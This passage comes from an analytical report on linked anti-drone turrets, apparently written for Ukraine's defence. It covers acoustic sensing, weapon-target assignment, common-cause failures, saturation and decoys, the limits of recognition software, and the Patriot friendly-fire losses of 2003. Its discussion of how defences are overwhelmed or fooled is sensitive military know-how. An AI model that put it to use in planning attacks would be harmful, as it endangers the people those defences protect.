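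The paper warrants some caution. An AI system helped write it, and a disclaimer says it may not represent NATO's position. It says Sky Fortress has about 14,000 sensors but also that the network must grow to about 12,500 to protect the whole country, perhaps because it combines figures from different years. It also reports that defenders once intercepted 80 of 84 drones, but that one result doesn't show how much the microphones contributed.

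Microphones give off no signal, so an enemy can't easily find or jam them. Losing a few also does little harm. But NSATU warns of decoys and cyberattacks, and the phones depend on mobile masts, so a long power cut could disconnect many sensors at once.

Sound is also slow. Noise from a drone 3 km away takes almost nine seconds to reach a microphone. In that time a drone at 180 km/h moves about 440 metres, and one at 500 km/h moves about 1.2 km. Software can correct for some of this delay by comparing several microphones, but the acoustic network is better for showing crews which way to look than for aiming a gun, especially against jet drones. A radar or the turret's own camera has to supply the accurate position.

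### Sharing out the targets

Suppose ten drones approach ten guns, and every gun can reach every drone. If the guns are unlinked and each picks one drone at random, the chance that no gun picks a particular drone is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. On average, about 3.5 drones pass without being fired at, while several guns fire at the same drone. If a command post assigns each gun a different drone, the guns fire at every drone.

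The gain in drones shot down is smaller. If each gun has a 40% chance of hitting the drone it fires at, assignment raises the average from about 3.4 kills to 4. The first gun often misses, so little is wasted when a second fires at the same drone. If every gun always hit, assignment would raise the average from 6.5 kills to 10.

Real crews don't choose targets at random. If they all fire at the leading drone, they do worse than if they chose at random, but if each crew fires at the nearest one, they may spread their fire quite well without any link. Assigning targets matters only where the guns' ranges overlap. Seventeen guns scattered across a city the size of Kyiv would seldom share a target, but several guns around one bridge would share targets.

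Giving each gun its own drone is not always the best plan. Researchers have studied the general question since the 1950s as the weapon-target assignment problem. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, state it in essentially this form:

minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^(xᵢⱼ)

Here Vⱼ is the value of target j, which for a city's defenders means the harm they expect if that drone gets through. The chance that one weapon of type i destroys target j is pᵢⱼ, and xᵢⱼ is the number of weapons of type i assigned to it. The expression in brackets is the chance that the target survives one such weapon. Π multiplies these chances over all the weapons assigned to the target, and Σ adds up the results for all the targets, each weighted by its value. The total is the harm the defenders should expect, which they want to minimize. Each xᵢⱼ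 must be a whole number, and the defenders can't assign more weapons than they have.

Suppose one drone is heading for a power station, with V set at 10, and another for a warehouse, with V set at 2. Two guns can reach both drones. One gun has a 50% chance of hitting either drone, and the other has a 40% chance. If the better gun fires at the power-station drone and the other fires at the warehouse drone, the expected harm is 10 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.6, or 6.2. If both guns fire at the power-station drone, the expected harm is 10 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 2, or 5. The software should therefore let the warehouse drone through, though the warehouse's owner might object. Somebody has to set these values, and it is not obvious who should do so in a scheme where businesses pay for their own guns.

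An exact solution is hard to find because the guns' contributions don't simply add up. If each gun has a 40% chance of killing a drone, a second gun firing at the same drone raises the chance of a kill by 24 percentage points, and a third raises it by about 14. The value of assigning a gun to a drone therefore depends on where the other guns are firing. There are 10 billion ways to assign ten guns to ten drones, and about 10²⁶ ways to assign 20 guns to 20 drones. The problem is NP-complete, which means, roughly, that nobody has found a method guaranteed to stay fast as the numbers of guns and drones grow.

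Some versions of the problem are much easier. If all the weapons are identical, the software can assign guns one at a time, each to the drone where it reduces expected harm the most. Norkin (2026) shows in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* that the formula reduces to an ordinary sum if every target gets exactly one weapon.

Researchers can also solve much larger cases of the full problem than they once could. In 2003 Ahuja and colleagues wrote that no existing exact method could handle even 20 weapons and 20 targets, but their own methods solved cases with 80 of each. *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) reports a method that can handle 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop, and that takes seconds on problems that used to take hours. A worst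 case could still be too hard for it, but for a few dozen turrets the calculation is no longer the main difficulty.

Good inputs are harder to get because the hit probabilities change every second as the drones move, and a target's value depends on where it is going, which the defenders may not know until it dives.

The guns also have to exchange this information. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) argues that a central computer is a bottleneck and a single point of failure. In its method, each unit calculates how much its own weapon would reduce the expected harm and sends that figure to its neighbours as a bid. Units pass the bids along until they agree on the assignments. They don't need information about each other's weapons, and the method is designed to limit messages, partly because radio transmissions can reveal a unit's position. It outperformed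 two older methods, but only in simulations. Using it in Kyiv would not remove central control, because Air Command would still have to permit the guns to fire.

### Backup guns and shared failures

Putting several guns around one target gives each drone more chances to be hit. If three guns each have a 40% chance of hitting a drone, and their failures are independent, the drone escapes all three with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so the group has about a 78% chance of hitting it.

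The 40% figure is only an illustration, and real weapons can perform far worse than engineers expect. *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999) reports that each American Patriot missile fired in the 1991 Gulf War apparently had a 9–25% chance of destroying its target, and possibly less, far below the original estimates. Iraq's missiles were badly built, so they broke up and swerved in flight, which made them harder to hit. If each gun had a 25% chance of stopping a drone, three guns would stop only 58% of drones.

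If linked guns fire in turn and stop as soon as one hits, they need about two bursts per drone on average instead of three, so they can move on to the next target sooner. This works only if there is time to see the result of each burst, which is doubtful against a drone that is in range for 14 seconds.

Guns that share equipment or weather don't fail independently. A common-cause failure is a single problem, such as fog, a lost link or a software error, that disables many of them at once. Wilkening accounts for this by multiplying the chance of a kill by the chance that no common-cause failure occurs. His examples include losing track of the target and a breakdown in the command system. A 10% chance of such a failure changes the results as follows.

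| Guns able to reach the drone | Independent failures only | With a 10% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 36% |
| 2 | 64% | 58% |
| 3 | 78% | 71% |
| 5 | 92% | 83% |
| 10 | 99% | 89% |

No number of guns can raise the last column above 90%. At first, adding a gun helps more than making the network more reliable. Going from three guns to four raises the figure from 71% to 78%, while halving the risk of a shared failure raises it only to 74%. With five guns, making the network more reliable helps more than adding a sixth.

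The average share of drones that get through doesn't show how likely many are to get through on the same night. If ten drones arrive on one night and each independently has a 29% chance of getting through, the chance that all ten do is about one in 200,000. If the same average includes a 10% chance of a shared failure that lets every drone through all night, the chance is at least one in ten. A city may cope much more easily with three hits a night than with seven good nights followed by ten hits in one night.

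Engineers in other fields have met the same problem. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, lists common-cause failures among the significant reasons why safety systems at nuclear plants are unavailable, because such failures can defeat built-in redundancy. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* describes an American missile defence interceptor that reportedly failed in a test because of a battery problem apparently common to all interceptors of two types. Earlier tests had not revealed the problem because their conditions were less demanding.

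Linking guns can make them all fail together, so linked guns are not always better. Suppose cueing raises each gun's chance of a hit from 30% to 40% but adds a 10% chance that the network fails and no gun hits. Three linked guns then stop 71% of drones and three unlinked ones 66%. With five guns the two are about equal, and with ten the unlinked guns do better, at 97% against 89%. This example leaves out fog, which would affect both groups. Linking therefore seems most useful where guns are sparse, as in Kyiv, and riskier where many guns defend one place.

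Designers could get most of both benefits by letting each gun go back to searching on its own when the network fails. Three such guns would stop about 77% of drones, assuming they can fire without approval sent over the failed link.

### Saturation

A gun also needs time for each target, say ten seconds to turn to a drone, get confirmation, fire and check the result. In clear weather, one gun can then engage four drones that arrive together at 180 km/h, but only one if they arrive at 500 km/h. If ten of the slower drones attack a bridge defended by three guns, the guns have time for 12 engagements and, with a 40% chance of success in each, shoot down about five drones. If the ten drones are fast, the guns engage three and shoot down one or perhaps two. Assigning targets to guns better can't help much against the fast drones, because seven of them arrive while every gun is busy.

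Stopping every drone is harder still. Even if each of ten drones faces a 95% chance of being shot down, the chance that none gets through is only 60%. If each gun has a 40% chance of shooting down a drone, it takes six guns per drone to reach 95%. If each gun has time for only one drone, the bridge needs 60 guns against ten drones.

Attackers can also concentrate their drones on one site. Ukraine has to choose in advance which sites to protect, and adding one gun at each of 17 sites costs about $2.6 million. Russia can send one more jet drone, which costs about as much as one gun, to any of them. The guns have an advantage over time because, unlike the drones, they can be reused. Russia would have to send an extra drone on about 17 nights to spend as much as Ukraine did. But Russia was already launching dozens of jet drones a night in October 2026, so this long-term advantage may not reassure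 the people near the bridge.

Attackers can add unarmed decoys to give the guns more targets. Wilkening counts the apparent targets in an attack as the real ones that the defence recognises plus the decoys that it mistakes for real ones. If ten armed drones arrive with 20 cheap decoys, and the software correctly labels 95% of the armed drones but also classes half the decoys as armed, the guns face an average of 19.5 apparent targets instead of ten. Raising the threshold for classing a drone as armed would remove some of the decoys, but the software would also miss more armed drones.

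## How well automatic target recognition works

The decoy calculation assumed that the software labels 95% of armed drones correctly. Savage (2023) of the defence publisher Janes reports that several companies were claiming similar rates, of 90% or 95%, for their drone detectors, and that this was partly why the Belgian military academy held a trial in October 2023 to develop a standard test. The companies may well have measured those rates honestly, but published experiments show that a recogniser's error rate can multiply when the camera, the background or the mix of objects changes.

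### Training and testing

Engineers train a recogniser on example images rather than writing rules for what a drone looks like. People first draw a box around every drone in the images. A training program then feeds the images to a neural network, a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, which produces its own boxes. The program compares these with the human-drawn boxes, changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole collection, often hundreds of times. The trained recogniser gives each box a class and a score, usually between 0 and 1. The score isn't necessarily a probability, so of the objects labelled as drones with a score of 0.9, far fewer than 90% may actually be drones.

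Testers then run the recogniser on labelled images it didn't train on. They have to hold back whole videos, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and a recogniser could do well by memorising them. A detection usually counts as correct if its box overlaps the box a person drew by at least half. Researchers often summarise the results as average precision, which is the share of detections that are real, averaged over the whole range of thresholds from strict to lenient. A perfect recogniser scores 1, or 100 on some scales. The measure is good for ranking recognisers, but a score of 0.74 doesn't mean the software finds 74% of drones.

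*Improving Small Drone Detection Through Multi-Scale Processing and Data Augmentation* (Laroca, dos Santos and Menotti, 2025) describes a recogniser that finished in the top three of the 2025 Drone-vs-Bird challenge, a research competition whose organisers supplied 77 labelled videos. The organisers had labelled the drones but not the birds, so the team added other datasets with both labelled. Some of the recogniser's apparent mistakes were errors in the labels. In two videos, the boxes marking the drones were probably out of sync with the picture.

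The recogniser shrinks each frame to 640 pixels across before examining it, so a drone 20 pixels wide in a 4K frame ends up only about three pixels wide. The team therefore ran the recogniser on the whole frame and again on four enlarged, overlapping parts, which raised average precision on seven trial videos from 0.55 to 0.74. Results for single videos ranged from 0.45 to 0.99. On one hillside video, enlarging the picture lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.50 because the recogniser mistook distant rocks and plants for drones, as the researchers sometimes did too.

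The 0.74 may be slightly too high, since the team moved videos between the training and trial groups partly based on earlier results. The organisers withheld the labels for the final test, which is a better safeguard. The recogniser also fills gaps by checking the six frames before and the six frames after each frame. At 25 frames a second, a turret would have to wait about a quarter of a second for the later frames, and a jet drone would fly another 40 metres in that time.

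### Thresholds and base rates

Laroca and colleagues found by experiment that a threshold of 0.375 suited their videos. The best threshold for a gun also depends on how many harmless objects pass in front of it. The table changes only the threshold. It assumes that 100 drones and 10,000 birds cross a sensor's view in a season, and that their scores form two bell curves that overlap slightly.

| Threshold | Drones detected | Drones missed | Birds that raise an alarm | Share of alarms that are drones |
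|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 500 | 17% |
| Medium | 95 | 5 | 100 | 49% |
| High | 90 | 10 | 36 | 71% |
| Very high | 80 | 20 | 9 | 90% |

At the medium threshold, the software detects 95% of drones and raises a false alarm for only 1% of birds. That sounds excellent, but it produces 95 true alerts and 100 false ones. Birds outnumber drones by 100 to one, so even a small percentage of them is a lot of birds. In general, with D drones, B birds, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f:

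share of alerts that are real = dD / (dD + fB)

Test collections seldom contain a mixture like this. *LAT-BirdDrone*, a collection of labelled flight paths, has 350 bird tracks and 315 drone tracks. On it, the same recogniser would raise about 299 true alerts and three or four false ones, so about 99% of its alerts would be real. A buyer who saw only that test would expect a smaller share of false alerts than the recogniser would produce outdoors.

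The mix of drones and birds also changes from night to night. According to UNITED24 Media, Russia launched more than 63,000 attack drones at Ukraine in the first nine months of 2026, or about 230 a day. During a mass attack, most fast objects heading for Kyiv may be drones, in which case nearly every alert is real. On a quiet morning with one drone among 10,000 birds, about one alert in a hundred is real.

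Linking the guns to a radar can reduce false alerts without any improvement in the recogniser. A Shahed flies faster than most birds, so the radar can discard slow objects before the recogniser processes camera images of them. If that removes nine birds in ten, the medium threshold gives 95 true alerts and ten false ones. Small quadcopters fly at the speed of birds, so a unit at the front benefits much less.

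A false-alarm rate also needs a unit, because two makers can both advertise "1%" and mean very different things. The example counts one decision per bird. A recogniser that raises a false alarm in 1% of video frames, at 25 frames a second, would do so every four seconds on average.

### Drones against birds

A distant drone or bird may cover only a few pixels, with no visible rotors or feathers, and even new recognisers struggle to tell them apart. *UAV-DETR* (2026) reports that its software still sometimes mistook birds for drones, mainly when a bird of similar shape flew close to a real drone in a low-resolution picture. The software also missed small drones against buildings with a lot of surface detail.

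Movement can also help software tell drones from birds. *Sequence Models for Drone vs Bird Classification* (2022) added a program that examines several frames together, because wingbeats can reveal a bird that looks like a drone in a single picture. In *Distinguishing a Drone from Birds Based on Trajectory Movement and Deep Learning*, Nesteruk, Nikitin and colleagues (2026) used only an object's path across the picture and its apparent size. Their software separated drones from birds reliably, but all the flights were simulated, so the birds flew the way the programmers expected birds to fly. A real buzzard circling on warm air moves quite smoothly and might be mistaken for a drone. The software may work outdoors, as its developers expect, but tests on simulated flights can't confirm that.

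Radar can detect the movement of wings and rotors. In half a second, the radar in *Modular Performance Analysis of a Cascaded TDM-MIMO FMCW Radar* captures about four beats of a bird's wings but at least 80 rotor cycles from any of the drones. The classifier recognised about 95% of birds when the signal was 100 times stronger than the noise, and 99% when it was stronger still. It was much worse at telling three types of drone apart, with an accuracy of about 63%, compared with 33% for guessing. An operator could therefore trust this radar to rule out a bird if the signal is strong, but could not rely on it to identify a drone's model and so work out whose it is.

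Cameras can also give good results when the place and the task stay fixed. *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (2025) describes a system that recognises birds of prey near wind turbines so that they can be protected. It classed 1.1% of other objects as birds and missed 0.7% of the birds. But the test site was near an airfield, and false alarms rose considerably when the researchers included pictures of paragliders, which look like birds from some angles. The system could also identify a bird's species with more than 99% accuracy after watching it for three or four seconds, which is fast enough for a wind turbine but often too slow for a gun facing a jet drone.

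### New cameras, backgrounds and weather

Many turrets need infrared cameras, which detect heat and so work at night. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, trained copies of one recogniser on different public collections of infrared video and tested every copy on all of them. The copy trained on the largest collection, with about 238,000 frames, missed 54% of the drones in unseen videos from that collection. It missed 93% in pictures from one unfamiliar camera, and 99.9% in a collection that showed heat in false colours instead of shades of grey, though those videos also differed in being filmed from a drone.

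Two of the cameras had filmed the same flights, so they can be compared more fairly. A recogniser trained on footage from the sharper camera worked almost as well on the other camera as one trained on that camera's own footage, with an average precision of 0.61 against 0.63. When tested on the sharper camera, a recogniser trained on the other camera's footage scored 0.46, against 0.69 for one trained on the sharper camera's footage. An army that buys a second make of camera for its turrets should therefore test the software again, even if the new camera is better.

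The miss rate also depended heavily on the background. Within the large collection, the recogniser missed 12% of drones over water, 22% against the sky and 68% in urban scenes. It missed 38% of drones that were clearly warmer or cooler than their surroundings, and 65% of those at a similar temperature. It also consistently mistook aircraft for drones, which is more dangerous than mistaking a bird for one.

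Lenhard and colleagues then compared seven networks of different sizes and designs, all trained on the large collection. Results varied less between networks than they had between training sets. The network that missed the fewest drones still missed 42% of them, and 37% of its detections were false. The largest network missed 54%, but only 3% of its detections were false. The researchers attributed the difference between these two partly to the threshold, which they had left at 0.25 for every network.

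These misses are counted per frame, so the results are less bad for a turret than they look. A tracking program can keep following a drone through several frames in which the recogniser misses it. But the misses cluster, because a drone that blends into a warm wall in one frame will usually blend into it in the next. If the frames were independent, with a 46% chance of success in each, the recogniser would almost certainly find the drone within half a second.

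Weather is harder to test because researchers have few pictures of bad weather. In *Beyond Clear Skies*, Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026) reviewed the public collections and found that real videos labelled as rainy or snowy mostly show grey skies or snow on the ground, with hardly any falling rain or snow. They used a game engine to produce 55,187 artificial pictures of drones over cities in rain, fog, snow and different seasons. Adding these to the training data reduced misses and false alarms in tests on real pictures. However, the real pictures covered summer and winter better than bad weather, so the tests provide little evidence of performance in thick fog.

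A recogniser can also fail on an ordinary object that the testers forgot to include. *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection* (2026) tested software that listens for the radio link between a drone and its controller. The software's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on scans with a linked drone and on scans of background signals) was 99.2%. The researchers then gave it 60 scans in which a controller was switched on but not linked to a drone, and it reported a linked drone in 30 of them.

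They retrained the software with such scans and limited how often it could make this mistake. In tests on all three drone models, false confirmations fell from 35% to 5%. But the share of real links that were confirmed fell from 90% to 40%, and the software declined to decide on 42% of scans. The tests were indoors, with the equipment about two metres away, so these percentages wouldn't carry over to a battlefield. The original 99.2% figure was correct for the cases it covered.

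### The shortcut in a famous radar test

In the late 1990s, US military research agencies released MSTAR, a collection of radar images of ten types of military vehicle, and researchers have tested target recognition on it ever since. An aircraft made the images with synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes from many points along the flight path into a detailed picture of the ground. Recent neural networks identify about 99% of the vehicles, but as early as 2004 critics warned that the training and test images had the same ground clutter, the radar echoes from the terrain around the vehicles.

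Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how much this matters by blanking out the vehicle. He set the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-pixel-wide image to zero in both the training and the test images, leaving only a thin frame of ground. A network trained on these frames still identified the vehicle correctly 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It had evidently learned to recognize the patch of ground that came with each type of vehicle.

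A newer collection was supposed to be harder. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) argued that MSTAR's ideal conditions can't show that recognition is solved, and introduced images of 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of scene. Shaya found the same shortcut there:

| Images shown to the network | Test in familiar scenes | Test in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 63.3% | 6.9% |
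| Vehicle only | 87.3% | 30.8% |

In new scenes, the network did better when the image showed only the vehicle, so the background was misleading it. Even then, it identified fewer than a third of the vehicles correctly, compared with 2.5% for guessing. A larger model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more.

Changing the radar's viewing angle had a similar effect. Accuracy averaged 57% when the training images were taken 15 degrees away from the test angle, and 26% when they were taken 45 degrees away. Shaya also tested what happens when only a few vehicles lack training images at the right angle. At a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on those vehicles fell to 9%, compared with 22% when every vehicle had the same gap, because the network mostly misidentified them as vehicles it had been trained on at that angle. Something similar could happen when a new type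 of drone appears over a city, because software that must choose from a list will label it as a type on that list, perhaps with a high score.

Turrets don't use this kind of radar, and a network that finds a drone in the sky has less scenery to use as a clue. But a test of turret software could still mislead buyers. If a maker films all its drones at one range and all its birds at a nearby lake, its software could get an excellent score without being good at telling them apart.

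### Camouflage and decoys

Opponents can also make recognition less accurate deliberately, by camouflaging their vehicles. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a recogniser on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on 303 real pictures of camouflaged ones. Average precision fell from 86.6 to 56.8 on a scale of 100, even though most of the pictures were close-ups in which the vehicle was plainly visible. The software mainly had trouble telling similar vehicles apart, which could lead it to mistake a defender's vehicle for an opponent's.

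The researchers recovered part of the loss by using an image-editing program to paint camouflage onto training pictures. This raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9 without making the recogniser noticeably worse on uncamouflaged ones. Just covering parts of the pictures with black bars raised it to 62.6, so some of the gain came from training on partly hidden vehicles.

The editing program was bad at imitating camouflage designed to work against several kinds of sensor, and its pictures made the recogniser slightly worse at handling real examples. After the team adjusted the program with 14 pairs of example pictures, the score for this type rose from 75.4 to as much as 79.8, but the version that did best on it did worse on camouflaged vehicles overall than the unadjusted one. The test set was small, and the team used only one recogniser. Even so, defenders can probably train for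 an alteration they have seen, with some drawbacks, and will probably do worse against a new one.

Combining different types of sensors makes targets harder to hide. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) argues that reliable detection of camouflaged vehicles depends on physical clues that no single type of sensor can provide. For example, paint that matches the grass doesn't hide the heat of an engine. Decoys likewise have to imitate a real target in every way that the defenders measure. But an unarmed drone with the same body and engine as an armed one may still pass for it, because the difference is inside.

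### Why people are harder to classify

The same problem is much worse with people. Finding a person in a picture is a fairly ordinary task for software, and some guns already do this or something close to it. A photo caption published by WBUR, a Boston radio station, describes a US Army machine-gun mount that combines automatic target detection with "user-specified target selection". The user would want to specify "hostile" rather than "civilian" or "surrendering", but these categories are not visible in a picture.

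People can label training pictures of a Shahed drone because they can identify it by its shape. To label a man "hostile", they would need to know what he meant to do, which a picture doesn't show. Suppose 100 men walk towards a fence at dusk, each with something long over his shoulder, and ten of them are attackers. If their pictures look alike, the software has to treat them all alike. However many such pictures it was trained on, it must either flag all 100 men, raising 90 false alarms, or flag none and miss the ten attackers.

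Uniforms, rifles and running are visible signs that human guards also rely on, and they improve the odds of identifying a target correctly. But friendly soldiers also carry rifles, and a wounded soldier wears the same uniform he fought in. Unlike a Shahed drone, which remains a target until it explodes, a person can change status within seconds, as when a soldier on the Korean border surrenders.

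Base rates are usually worse as well. If two attackers and 10,000 farmers approach a fence in a year, a recogniser that detects 95% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of farmers would probably flag both attackers and about 100 farmers. Those rates are far better than anyone should expect from a system that has to recognise intentions.

Shortcuts would be hard to discover. If most of the "hostile" training pictures came from one stretch of fence, or showed young men, the software could rely on location or age, much as the radar network relied on the ground. Shaya could find the radar network's shortcut because he knew which vehicle was in each image. An army often doesn't know afterwards whether the person its gun shot was an attacker. If it wrongly records him as one and trains the software on the picture, the software can learn to repeat the mistake.

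### What a network does to errors

Suppose each of Kyiv's 17 turrets has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in any given hour, and any one of them can alert the whole network. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in an hour is 1 − 0.99¹⁷, or about 16%. On average, the network would have a false alarm in nearly four hours of each day. The command post can reduce this by raising every turret's detection threshold, but the turrets would then miss more real targets.

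When several sensors watch the same piece of sky, the network can require them to agree before it reports a target. If each of three sensors independently reports a target with probability p, the chance that at least two do is 3p²(1 − p) + p³. A two-of-three vote therefore cuts a 1% false-alarm rate to about 0.03% and raises a 90% detection rate to about 97%. Changing a sensor's detection threshold cannot reduce both false alarms and missed targets in this way.

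The vote works only if the errors are independent. Turrets that run the same software on similar pictures often err together, since whatever made one of them take a gull for a drone is likely to affect the next. A simple way to estimate the damage is to assume that on some share of objects all three sensors give the same answer, right or wrong, and that on the rest they are independent. For the earlier 100 drones and 10,000 birds:

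| Objects on which all three sensors agree automatically | Drones detected | Birds that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 3 |
| 10% | 96 | 13 |
| 50% | 94 | 51 |
| All | 90 | 100 |

Even a 10% overlap makes false alarms four times as frequent. Buying different software for each turret may not prevent this. The seven networks that Lenhard and colleagues compared had much the same weaknesses, including very small drones, built-up backgrounds and similar temperatures. All seven were trained on the same pictures and belonged to the same family of designs, so more varied software might do better.

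Voting can also make detection worse if each sensor finds a drone less than half the time, because most of the sensors will usually miss it. The largest network in the infrared test found 46% of drones per frame, and a two-of-three vote among independent copies of it would find about 44%.

Different viewpoints should help more than different software. A drone that appears against a block of flats from one turret may appear against open sky from a turret on the other side, and in the infrared test the recogniser missed far fewer drones against the sky. This is an advantage of linking guns, although Kyiv's turrets are mostly too far apart to cover the same drone.

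Mixing types of sensor also helps. An insect close to the lens may look like a distant drone, but the two sound different. Laroca and colleagues cite an earlier system with infrared cameras, ordinary cameras and microphones. Insects and clouds caused most of the cameras' false alarms, and requiring two sensors to agree reduced these errors considerably.

But if a radar and a camera must both confirm a drone, the system will reject the radar's correct detections when fog blocks the camera's view. The command post could rely on the radar alone in fog, but it would then lose the camera's protection against false alarms when operators can also see least.

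Buyers of linked sensors should therefore ask which objects fooled each sensor, as well as how many. Three sensors that each raise false alarms for 100 out of 10,000 birds are much more useful together if each is fooled by mostly different birds.

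## Accidental shootings by automatic weapons

Outsiders seldom hear when a gun turret's software mistakes a friend for a target. Such mistakes by missile batteries are better documented publicly, because a missing jet is hard to hide and boards of inquiry spend months working out why a crew fired. These batteries are relevant here because they work in much the same way as gun turrets. A Patriot battery, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and short-range ballistic missiles, has a radar that produces tracks, software that classifies each track, an identification friend or foe (IFF) interrogator, data links to other units, and a crew that approves a launch or has a chance to stop it.

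*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, covers three airliners that missile crews shot down between 1988 and 2020 and the friendly jets that Patriot missiles destroyed in 2003. The jets should have been easier to recognise than the airliners, since military aircraft carry coded transponders and follow their own side's flight plans.

### A British Tornado over Kuwait

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises an RAF board's inquiry into the loss of a Tornado jet on the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war. The jet was the second of two RAF Tornados returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait.

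A Patriot battery watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles tracked ZG710 as it began its descent. The battery's computer used criteria to recognise anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions and so threaten the battery itself. The criteria covered the many such missiles available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a jet coming in to land met them.

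The crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and their rules allowed them to fire at such a missile in self-defence. Their missile hit ZG710 at about 5,500 metres and instantly killed both people aboard.

According to a US Central Command report cited by FlightGlobal, the operators were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks and fired when the Tornado was 25 km away. The battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi missile the day before, which may have made them more inclined to trust the next alert.

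IFF failed on both the aircraft and the battery. The ground crew had successfully tested the Tornado's encrypted transponder mode before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could send the encrypted query but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted reply that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but they may have mattered less than that suggests, because a transponder without power presumably couldn't have answered in either mode.

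The battery also lacked a data link because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It contacted its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working largely on its own, not that the weapon chose its own targets. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise ZG710 as a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder if they had had a wider picture of the airspace. Of these accidents, this one provides the strongest evidence that linking a weapon to other sensors can prevent friendly fire.

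A short delay would probably have saved the Tornado too, since the computer would have reclassified the track as the flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and included little on how to spot a false alarm.

The board listed eight contributory factors. As the junior defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament, no single cause was to blame, though any one of several repairs might have been enough to prevent the engagement. The board was certain that a working encrypted transponder would have prevented it. The commander who reviewed the board's findings recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a controller after take-off, an easy way to test the transponder in flight.

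### A missile that did not exist

Later in the same war, a Patriot killed the US Navy pilot Nathan White as he flew his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004). The fullest explanation comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and later studied both shootings for the Army.

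Hawley (2017) recounts in *Patriot Wars* that after the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They kept the batteries in automatic mode, in which a Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, but put the launchers on standby. A battery could then fire at a ballistic missile only if a track was classified as one, the automatic setting was on and a launcher was at ready. Since the automatic setting stayed on, only the launchers' standby status kept a battery from firing at a false track.

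Electromagnetic interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who controlled several batteries from the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become available fired.

The weapon was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile that flies into its target and uses its own seeker for the last part of the flight. No ballistic missile was there, and the seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

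The US Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, gives a different account in its short public summary, in which the system classified the aircraft itself as an attacking ballistic missile. Hawley's version is more specific and explains how a jet on its way to a carrier could be hit without resembling a ballistic missile, but he published it 14 years after the event. The difference matters for the remedy because a good IFF reply might have corrected a misclassification of the jet. If the track did not correspond to a real object, the crew had no reason to query the F/A-18, and its transponder may have been irrelevant. The board's summary does not report what IFF showed.

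Hawley doubts that the crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. An Army inquiry nevertheless recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, finding that there was enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. He is probably right about the order, which was reasonable for someone who had forgotten, or never knew, what it would trigger. But whether the director should have aborted the missile after launch depends on how many seconds were left.

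The accident also shows a danger in adding a safeguard to a system that wasn't designed for it. Putting launchers on standby let commanders take a second look, but it also changed what "ready" meant at the batteries, while the person giving the order still understood the word in its old sense.

### Crews trained to trust the machine

The Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole war and found three main shortfalls. The encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Different air-defence systems could not reliably exchange tracks or match tracks of the same object, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Finally, the operating procedure was largely automatic, and crews had learned to trust the software.

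That procedure suited a war with heavy missile attacks. But in 30 days, the batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged. With so many flights, even rare errors add up, as they did with birds and drones. If the software mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alerts alongside the nine real ones, and a crew that trusted every alert would be wrong almost a third of the time.

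Hawley traces the problem to Patriot's design. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it cannot fire until an operator approves, and an automatic mode. Engineers adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the early 1970s. Safeguard was built to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where few friendly objects fly and a missed warhead could destroy a city. Patriot operates in much more crowded airspace. When the Army introduced it in the 1980s, the guidance to units was not to use the automatic mode.

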